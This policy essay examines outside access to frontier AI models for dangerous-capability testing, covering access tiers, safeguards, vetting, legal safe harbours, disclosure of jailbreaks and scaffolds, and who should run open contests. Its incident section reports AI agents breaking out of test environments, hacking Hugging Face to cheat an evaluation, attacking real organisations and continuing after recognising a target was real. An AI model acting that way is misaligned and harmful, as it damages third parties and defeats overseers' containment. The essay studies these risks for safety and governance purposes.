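In June 2026, an outsider testing how well Anthropic's latest model could hack would have learned more from the restricted Mythos 5 than from the public Fable 5. Open evaluation has this problem with every strong model. Anyone can test a released version, but by then criminals can use it too, and its safeguards may hide abilities that would show up in versions that are less safe to share.

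### Five kinds of access

An outside tester may get access to a released product, a research interface, a version with reduced safeguards, an unreleased model, or the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. These can overlap. For example, a government institute may test an unreleased model with reduced safeguards.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What can go wrong | Who has it now |
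|---|---|---|---|
| Released product | What an ordinary user can get from the model | Safeguards and usage limits hide abilities, and any danger is already public | Anyone with an account |
| Research interface | More precise estimates, and what further training would bring out | Testers may uncover trade secrets or train the safeguards away | Mostly chosen evaluators, though developers have sometimes opened parts of it |
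| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | A tester may misuse it, or its agents may attack outsiders | Government institutes, some vetted contestants and approved security professionals |
| Unreleased model | Whether the developer should release it | Leaks, delays, and changes to the model after the test | Government institutes and a few chosen evaluators |
| Weights | Almost anything, including how the model works internally | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall it | The developer, or everyone if the developer publishes them |

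Some research interfaces show log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. These can help testers a great deal in measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. A tester who can only repeat the question needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This method is less useful for a long hacking task, because an agent can complete it in many different ways.

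Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the same figures can reveal a model's size and design. They also discuss fine-tuning, which can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary requests miss. The deepest access they describe lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal calculations. A developer can offer this through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers, but as of January 2026 they had found no case of outside evaluators trying it on a closed model.

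Testers also need time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 20 days is short for an open contest. CAI's builders spent 500 hours on their scaffold, which is more than three people can work in 20 eight-hour days. A contest on an unreleased model would therefore mostly test tools entrants already had.

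### How much safeguards can hide

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved cybersecurity professionals models that refuse fewer requests. The Blue tier removes the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to do security work and refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%.

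Most of this difference seems to come from refusals rather than ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn a known browser flaw into a full attack, Sol without its filters did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. A tester who had only the public product and counted refusals as failures could have badly underestimated Sol's ability.

Removing the filters barely changed the completion rate, because Sol's training still made it refuse. An agreement to give outsiders a model "without safeguards" should therefore specify which safeguards the developer will remove. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

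Some contests work well even when the models have safeguards. Agents using public models did very well in Palisade's first competition, where the tasks were artificial puzzles. Refusals are more of a problem when a task resembles a real crime, and governments are most interested in these tasks.

### Letting some people see more

Gray Swan deals with the problem by running both public and private contests. Its chief executive told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has safeguards. The private contests for AI developers sometimes use models without safeguards, and entrants must pass vetting and sign a confidentiality agreement.

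OpenAI's biology bounty is also open only to approved applicants, who must give their name, affiliation and experience. They attack models already on the market, so the vetting does not give them access to a more revealing version. OpenAI presumably vets applicants to control who gets paid to look for ways around its biological safeguards.

Daybreak users get a more revealing model. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires legal attestations, and from 1 September 2026 it required individual users to have a hardware security key. But the programme is for defensive work on systems that users own or have permission to test. OpenAI also forbids users to pass their access to third parties, so a contest operator could not lend its Daybreak account to entrants, and OpenAI would have to approve them itself.

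Government testers have some of the widest access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers took part, but voluntarily, and that CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

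Anthropic plans to let "embedded evaluators" into the company with access similar to an employee's. They could observe training and question staff, which contest entrants cannot do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first is the consulting firm Accenture. Companies still control much of what such evaluators can see.

Charnock and colleagues argue that European rules may require wider access. They interpret the EU's code as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning, for monitoring after release. If the European Commission agrees, more independent researchers could get these versions, but access would still be far from open to anyone who wanted to enter a contest.

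All these arrangements require somebody to choose the testers, and choosing by credentials can exclude skilled people. The Melbourne lawyer who did best on the original Arena, for example, would have had little relevant experience to list on an application. Gray Swan reduces this problem by inviting the top performers in its public contests to work on private tests. Contest results are better evidence of skill than a job title, but the company has to check people's motives separately.

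An operator could also let anyone enter the contest without giving them access to the restricted model. Entrants would build their scaffolds on the public version, and the developer's staff would run the finished scaffolds on the restricted one, then send back scores and perhaps an edited log. The scaffolds would probably perform somewhat worse, since people improve a scaffold by watching how it fails. But the developer could use an unknown person's method without trusting that person with a dangerous model.

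### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Outsiders can get into trouble even for testing a released product. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A small prize may not make up for a ban, especially if the researcher uses the same account for other work.

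Companies may also ban people by mistake. In November 2026, an OpenAI user claimed they lost their account for using Codex to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. An OpenAI engineer replied that users should not be banned just for reverse-engineering devices, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that the company was fixing the problem. An accidental ban can deter researchers as much as a deliberate one, because they cannot predict what will trigger it.

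Testers also face legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also may not protect someone who gets a model to give dangerous advice, because that is not necessarily a security flaw.

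*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer legal safe harbours to the people who find them. It also proposes standard rules of engagement, so that researchers know what they may do before they start.

HackerOne published a safe harbour of this kind in January 2026. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes what a company promises when it adopts the framework:

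- It treats good-faith AI research as authorised and will not take legal action over it.
- It grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service.
- It supports the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised research.

HackerOne's customers can each choose whether to adopt the framework. Some companies have their own policies for conventional security research. IBM (2025) protects people who test for a security flaw, take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. That wording suits bug hunters better than entrants in an elicitation contest, because a scaffold that makes a model twice as good at hacking reveals an ability, which may not count as a security flaw. A contest operator should therefore ask the developer to explicitly authorise elicitation.

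"Good faith" can also be hard to define. HackerOne gives extortion as a clear example of bad faith and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. This helps less in AI testing, which has had less time to develop common practices.

A safe harbour includes a company's promise not to sue researchers. It does not give them a better version of the model, and it may not prevent an automatic ban unless the company links the promise to particular accounts. HackerOne's framework also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If an entrant's agent broke into a hospital's computers during a contest, the developer's promise would not bind the hospital.

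### When agents leave the test

The best argument for open access is that it brings in people with methods the developer lacks. In three incidents in 2026, agents under test acted against real organisations, which is the best argument against open access.

Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In one run, the model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems.

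AISI also had an incident at the end of July, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that these attempts failed and, as far as it knew, caused no real-world harm.

Agents went astray in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched and 1 in 12 of AISI's. The rates are not comparable, because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, while Anthropic believed its tests were sealed off. Even at the lower rate, if 100 teams in a contest each ran an agent 1,000 times under similar conditions, about four runs would end with an attack on a real organisation.

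These organisations have security staff and much more testing experience than most contest entrants. If they could not keep their agents inside the test, many amateur teams would probably fail too. However, all three were testing models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the incidents are a much stronger reason to restrict access to models with reduced safeguards than to close contests that use released products.

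The risk of deliberate misuse follows the same pattern. Criminals who enter a contest on a public product get no more access than an ordinary account provides, but those who get into a private contest may obtain a model that will help with almost anything.

Elicitation contests carry an extra risk because they encourage teams to spend heavily on very hard tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI reports that the agents responsible for the incident had used an unusually large amount of reasoning and rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. An operator can reduce this pressure by removing tasks that may have no solution and by letting agents report that they are stuck, but some pressure will remain because elicitation bounties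 are meant to reward persistence on tasks that earlier teams failed.

### Keeping entrants' agents inside the contest

Gray Swan runs its contests in simulated environments. Its staff and outside specialists try to break out of these environments, and the company monitors what the agents do during the contest. The rule that a person must direct each agent adds another check, but it makes the contest a poorer test of what an agent can do alone. An operator who wants to measure autonomy could have a person watch the agent and stop it if necessary, without helping it.

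Operators have to monitor a test while it runs, because reading the records after a contest would help them understand an attack but would not stop it. The first of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but the company did not find it until July, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic concludes that it and its testing partner should have checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the logs in real time.

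Agents also need accurate instructions. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, so they at first mistook real companies for part of the exercise. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's agents knew they had access, but the institute had not explicitly told them what they must not do with it. A contest operator should list the systems agents may access and say plainly that everything else is off limits.

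Instructions alone are not enough. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real but carried on. A newer research model also realised this and stopped, but only after breaking into a company's application. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, so operators should not rely on newer models to stop themselves.

Palisade's first contest would be harder to contain today. Entrants ran their agents on their own computers, so the organisers could not isolate the environment or watch every action. If entrants submit their agents and the operator runs them, one team can control the network and stop a run, but the operator has to pay for the computing and accept responsibility for any accident.

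### Open-weight models

Anyone can hold a much less restricted contest on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Entrants can run, fine-tune and inspect it on their own machines without depending on a company account. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that excessive safeguards on commercial models were pushing him towards open-weight ones. He has used one such model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden commands in a gas monitor.

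A contest on such a model can also show more realistically how it could be misused. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. Letting entrants test a version without safeguards therefore gives them little beyond what a capable criminal could already get. If that version does well, defenders learn what they may soon face.

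Results from open-weight contests do not transfer directly to closed models, which may have different abilities and respond to different scaffolds, but they may still provide a useful warning. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as the models involved. A contest operator could save the best scaffolds and ask developers to run them on their closed models.

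Running a large model locally requires expensive hardware and some technical skill, so entry is not equally open to everyone. An operator could rent the hardware and give each team the same amount of computing, which would also make their results easier to compare.

Testing an open-weight model after release comes too late to prevent harm. Anthropic could switch off Fable, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has a strong reason to hold a private contest before release, and to let contestants fine-tune the model and try to remove its safeguards. If they find a serious danger, the developer can still keep the weights private.

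### Changing access as models improve

Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators deeper access when more depends on the result. For a minor update, evaluators could question the model and its less guarded versions. For a large increase in ability, they would also be able to fine-tune the model and see its log-probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues think developers could allow now. If a release decision depended on the evaluation, evaluators might also inspect the model's internal calculations.

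Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the risks with accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything evaluators do, and access only to what each person needs. These measures are sensible against leaks and misuse by people. But they wrote six months before the incidents of July 2026 and were not mainly concerned with agents that leave the test environment. A confidentiality agreement does nothing to contain such an agent, and an account may expire too late to stop it.

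A stronger model needs deeper testing by a smaller group, at least at first. The developer could start with government institutes and vetted teams working in sealed environments, then hold a public contest on the released version. It could open a version with fewer safeguards to contestants later, once open-weight models had similar abilities and criminals would gain little from it. Waiting that long would make this later contest less useful as a warning, but the results could still show which scaffolds earlier testers had missed.

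Operators need to review their environments as well as their entry rules. Anthropic now thinks a hacking test with only fictional targets can be dangerous, because a capable agent is a threat even when it has no sensitive information. An environment that contained the agents of March 2025 may not contain those of 2027. Before adding a new model to a contest, the operator should let it try to escape while staff watch and can disconnect it.

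## What should be published, to whom and when?

After a contest, the operator has to decide who learns the scores and who learns how the winning agents got them. Researchers who find a software bug usually tell its maker and wait for a fix before publishing, which works because most bugs can be fixed. For example, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

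When a scaffold makes a released model better at a dangerous task, the model's developer may have no flaw to fix, because the model is working as designed and the scaffold is somebody else's software. The developer of a closed model can add filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little once people have downloaded it. Publishing the scaffold gives the ability to everyone who can run it. Even a brief description can reveal the method, since the improvement may be as simple as the one sentence that Google's team added to Meta's buffer-overflow test.

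Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a company can usually block a jailbreak once it knows about it. They quote Google's opposing view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is Google's reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Both views could be right, because blocking one jailbreak method is quicker than removing the weakness it exploits.

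### Coordinated disclosure without a patch

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees to an embargo, usually of a few months. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell them all and arrange a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988. The deadline gives companies a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and no single company can suppress the finding.

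An embargo on a capability finding has to give people time to prepare in ways other than patching, so it can't simply end when a patch is ready. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for this, based on interviews with 66 experts. Finders would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, preferably in the US government, and the coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", including government agencies, AI companies and businesses such as DNA suppliers.

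One of its hypothetical cases closely resembles an elicitation contest. Biosecurity researchers use scaffolding and fine-tuning to show that a biological design tool is more dangerous than its developer thought. A government laboratory checks the finding, DNA suppliers improve their screening, and officials ask the developer to restrict access. Defenders have roughly 6–12 months to prepare before others could build a similar tool.

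The proposal estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff would cost $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is far more than most bounties pay, but several agencies might have to work on each report.

The proposal would leave fine-tuning techniques out of the reports to protect trade secrets. That is reasonable when a developer reports on its own model, but an outsider's finding may consist almost entirely of the technique. A coordinator that did not receive it could not check the result or tell whether the technique worked on other models.

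### A standard report and somewhere to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for safe harbours. It also proposed a standard flaw report, broader disclosure programmes and a central body to forward reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains how these three measures would work together.

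The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. For harmful answers, it should also include how often they appear, so the developer can tell a persistent weakness from a fluke. Each developer would accept reports about safety as well as security, allow anonymity and let the finder follow what happens to the report.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report of a flaw to everyone affected, including developers, companies that build on their models and government agencies. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public. This would help because flaws often carry over between models. In Gray Swan's contest, for example, someone who reported an attack on Claude Opus 4.5 only to Anthropic would often have left the other companies exposed.

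Developers have been slow to create the programmes. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

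Work on a standard report has progressed further. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that three allowed anonymity, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. They then built an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, with six required fields and others that appear only when relevant. It produces one report that a finder can send to many organisations.

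*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released their flaw-reporting system, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few recipients.

One of its routes leads to CERT/CC, which does part of what the proposed centre would do. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review the reports, arrange disclosure with affected companies where warranted, and can issue the public identifiers that security teams use to track software flaws.

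This route suits a jailbreak or an agent hijacking better than an elicitation result. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows the violation of a policy, and a scaffold that doubles a model's score may not violate any policy. The form also accepts "hazards", conditions that may lead to harm, so an entrant could report the scaffold as one. But the recipient would still need to know how to respond to a hazard that no company can patch.

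### Five policies in use

Existing programmes range from publishing everything to forbidding finders to talk about what they found. The table includes one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress.

| Policy | Example | Who gets the result | Who gets the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Palisade's misalignment bounty | Everyone | Everyone |
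| Delayed publication | Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks | Anthropic first, the public later | Anthropic first, the public later if the finder publishes it |
| Scores without methods | GAO's tests of four chatbots | Everyone, but without the chatbots' names | GAO, not the public |
| Disclosure to government only | CAISI's model assessments since June 2026 | Officials | Officials |
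| Secrecy by contract | OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties | The developer | The developer |

Because Palisade published the submissions, other researchers can rerun the examples and disagree with its choice of winners. Publishing them posed little danger, since the examples showed agents cheating at games and tests. Publishing a scaffold for solving artificial hacking puzzles is riskier, but may be worthwhile if similar tools are already public.

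Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement. People who find a jailbreak may tell other affected companies, but they must agree with Anthropic on when to publish. This rule works best with a deadline, because otherwise the developer can keep asking for more time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has no equivalent channel for biological or chemical jailbreaks. They attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable, although Anthropic could reasonably think that biological jailbreak methods are harder to publish safely.

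GAO's report shows both the value and the limits of publishing results alone. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and got past all four systems' safeguards in less than 12 hours. They obtained information for attack plans that GAO judged largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons.

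The findings were enough for Senator Maggie Hassan to promise a hearing. But the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. Readers without the prompts can't easily tell how much the models contributed. They also can't compare the products, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for that.

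Gray Swan combines several of these policies by publishing success rates, sending each company the attacks on its own models, and giving the full data to the British and American institutes. CAISI expected its copy to include the strategies that entrants had submitted. This arrangement is better than giving everything to one party, because the public can see which models failed and the institutes can study attacks that might work on several models.

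### Confidentiality agreements

OpenAI requires participants in its biology bounty to keep "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" confidential. Anthropic's confidentiality rules cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. A company can pay for evidence that its safeguards failed, grade that evidence by rules it does not publish, and bar the finder from disclosing it.

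The bounty agreements also do not clearly allow a finder to warn other developers about a jailbreak that works on their models too, so the most serious findings may be the hardest to share. Some researchers avoid the bounties for this reason. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

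The argument for secrecy is that criminals also read published methods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and they do not want anyone to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. A company might add that even announcing a success encourages people to look for the method.

These are good reasons to withhold prompts and scaffolds, but weak reasons to hide how many people found a universal jailbreak or how long the company took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers immediately. Both authors have had companies ignore or dispute their findings, so they are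 not neutral, but their proposal addresses the main danger of openness.

For an elicitation result, the agreement would need a fixed end date. If it expired only after a fix, a finding with no fix would stay secret permanently.

Strict secrecy can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its commitments. An entrant who finds a dangerous scaffold for a public model can post it without the operator's permission, but fair terms give that person a reason to cooperate.

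Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have not settled how open bounty programmes for AI safeguard bypasses should be. They welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties but warned that handling reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, which would also leave fewer embarrassing findings to withhold.

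### The halt to American reports

Until June 2026, CAISI published assessments that outsiders could compare with developers' claims. One of the last covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CAISI tested the model on 285 hacking challenges and found it about eight months behind the best closed models at hacking.

White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the executive order of 2 June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the publishing halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

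The rules for the new system are secret too. By early August, the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework but had not said what it contained or when companies would start using it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter in which five senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the government decides to restrict a model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit.

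CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

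The White House stopped assessments of particular models, but other work has appeared since the halt. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks made through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). On 24 November, CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

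CAISI has reasons to keep some of its findings secret, especially those from classified tests. But GAO published its conclusions about dangerous uses of four commercial products without revealing its methods, and CAISI could do the same. For now, the public depends more on developers' reports than on government testers to learn what the testers find. These reports are useful but not independent. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

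The halt also weakens the case for sending contest results only to the government. An operator that did so could not be sure that anyone outside the government would hear of them, or that officials would warn other developers.

### One finding under each policy

Suppose a contest uses harmless laboratory problems as a proxy for dangerous biological work. A released model scored 30% in its developer's tests, and an entrant's scaffold raises the score to 60%. The operator confirms the result on hidden problems and finds that the scaffold also works on several rival models, including an open-weight one. The developer's tests therefore missed half of the performance now known to be possible, although the higher score does not prove that the model could help to make a weapon.

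In this example, which uses invented numbers, the operator confirms the result at month 0. Defenders, such as DNA suppliers and health agencies, need six months to prepare once they have the method, and criminals would find it themselves after four months. The length of the dangerous period then depends on whom the operator tells.

| Policy | Criminals have the method | Defenders are ready | Dangerous period |
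|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Publication after six months, with defenders told at once | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Score published at once, method given only to defenders | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Government only, with officials telling defenders after three months | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 months |
| Secrecy by contract | Month 4 | Month 13 | 9 months |

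Full publication lets every developer check its model on the first day, but criminals can also start using the method that day. If the operator instead publishes only the score, the public learns that the developer's 30% figure was too low. Under the table's assumptions, this news leads more criminals to search for the method, so they find it in two months.

Disclosure to the government could work as well as delayed publication if officials told the defenders immediately, but the table assumes that they take three months. Developers, scientists and voters would also keep relying on the 30% figure unless the government corrected it.

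Secrecy by contract does worst here because only the original developer knows about the method. That developer may block the scaffold on its own model within weeks, but criminals can still use the open-weight model. The other defenders learn of the method in month 7, when somebody notices misuse, and need another six months to prepare.

If nobody else would ever find the method, secrecy would cut the dangerous period to zero, compared with six months under full publication. Nobody has measured how quickly people rediscover dangerous scaffolds, but duplicate reports are common in software security. Operators should therefore not count on a method staying secret for long.

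The best policy in this case would be to publish the score and the scaffold separately. The operator would immediately give both to the affected developers, a government institute and the defenders who need them. After six months, it would publish the score, the computing budget and the amount of human help, even if a developer objected. It would withhold the scaffold for longer if publishing it would still help criminals more than defenders, but let vetted evaluators run it on new models in the meantime.

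The entrant would need a reason to observe the embargo. The operator could pay half of the prize on confirming the result and half when the embargo ended, and promise public credit for the score. These terms should be in the contest rules from the start, because the operator will have much less influence over an entrant who already has the scaffold.

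## Who should run and pay for open evaluation?

The operator of an open programme may hold hidden tasks, a developer's unreleased model and a scaffold too dangerous to publish, and it decides who gets the money. Entrants, developers and governments therefore all have to trust it, but most organisations that could run such a programme depend on one of these groups for income or access.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest a way to choose who develops a test. They would rule out any organisation that lacks the necessary expertise, access to the model, security clearance or money. Among the rest, they would favour whoever could do good work quickly and had few reasons to play down the risk. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could detect bad work. These criteria apply equally well to choosing who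 runs a contest.

Under this scheme, government institutes would write the tests that need classified information about biological weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several outside groups to run tests of hacking ability that need only ordinary access to a model, because many people outside government have the skills. Open hacking contests are tests of this kind, and their results are easy to check because the operator can rerun a winning agent.

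The table applies the criteria to five possible operators. An "intermediary" here is a new body that would stand between developers and testers.

| Operator | Independence | Skill | Access to models | Security | Lasting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, because a result can delay its own product | High for its own models | Full | Keeps the model in-house | Ample, but it can stop paying at any time |
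| Contest platform | Mixed, because developers are sponsors and customers | High at attracting and judging entrants | Whatever developers lend | Has to contain entrants' agents | Depends on the next sponsor |
| Non-profit | Good if it refuses developers' money | High, but with few staff | Whatever developers grant | Varies | Donations |
| Government | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | High in Britain, thinly spread in the US | Wide, but mostly voluntary | Can handle classified work | Depends on annual budgets |
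| Intermediary | Depends on who pays and who appoints its board | Would have to hire or contract it | Needs a law or an agreement | Would have to build it | Good if fees are compulsory |

### Developers

A developer has plenty of money, can run an outsider's scaffold on a version of the model without safeguards, and can act on the result the same day. But it would be paying people to find reasons to delay its own product, and it could decide which findings count and which to publish, as OpenAI does in its biology bounties.

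Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) also object, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, that a developer recruiting its own volunteer network draws testers towards its own models. They give OpenAI's Red Teaming Network as a possible example. They want an independent party to coordinate such efforts, because otherwise a less famous company with an equally dangerous model might attract hardly any testers.

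Developers are therefore better suited to supplying models, computing and money than to judging entries.

### Contest platforms

Gray Swan has the best record of any platform at getting large numbers of people to attack frontier models. A government that wanted to hold a contest next month would struggle to build its own community of attackers and judging system.

It has a conflict of interest because AI developers sponsor its public contests and also buy private ones. Four developers sponsored the October 2026 contest. A developer that disliked the results could stop sponsoring and buying contests.

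Some evidence suggests that Gray Swan can displease a sponsor without losing its support. Google DeepMind helped pay for the October contest after Gray Swan and its partners published results in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack. The British and American institutes also received the full data from the earlier contest, so Gray Swan could not easily have hidden a bad result from them. But outsiders cannot see the results of private contests, or know whether a developer declined to enter a model it expected to do badly.

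Gray Swan also sells tools for defending AI systems, so it benefits when people think these systems are easy to attack. That interest does not cancel out its dependence on developers, because a platform with both interests could truthfully report that every model is vulnerable while avoiding comparisons that embarrass a particular customer.

It would help if the platform fixed the list of models before the contest, barred sponsors from withdrawing a model after seeing its scores, and published how much of its income comes from each developer. It could also seek several sponsors for each contest, so that it depends less on any one of them. If the four sponsors in October paid equal shares of the $300,000 pool, losing one would have left $225,000.

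Hack The Box depends less on AI developers because it sells training to security teams. But that business also gives it a reason to favour certain findings, especially that trained people still matter and do best with AI. A government that used several platforms would be less exposed to the interests of any one of them.

### Non-profits

A non-profit can refuse payment from the companies it examines. METR did so when it helped investigate how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR could afford this because donors had promised it about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

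Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access to models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between developers and outside evaluators, who work without a uniform set of rules. A developer could respond to an unfavourable report by giving the evaluator less time with its next model.

METR is also short of people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. This is a good argument for open contests, which can use the skills of people who would never take a job at METR, though METR would still need staff to write the tasks and check the results.

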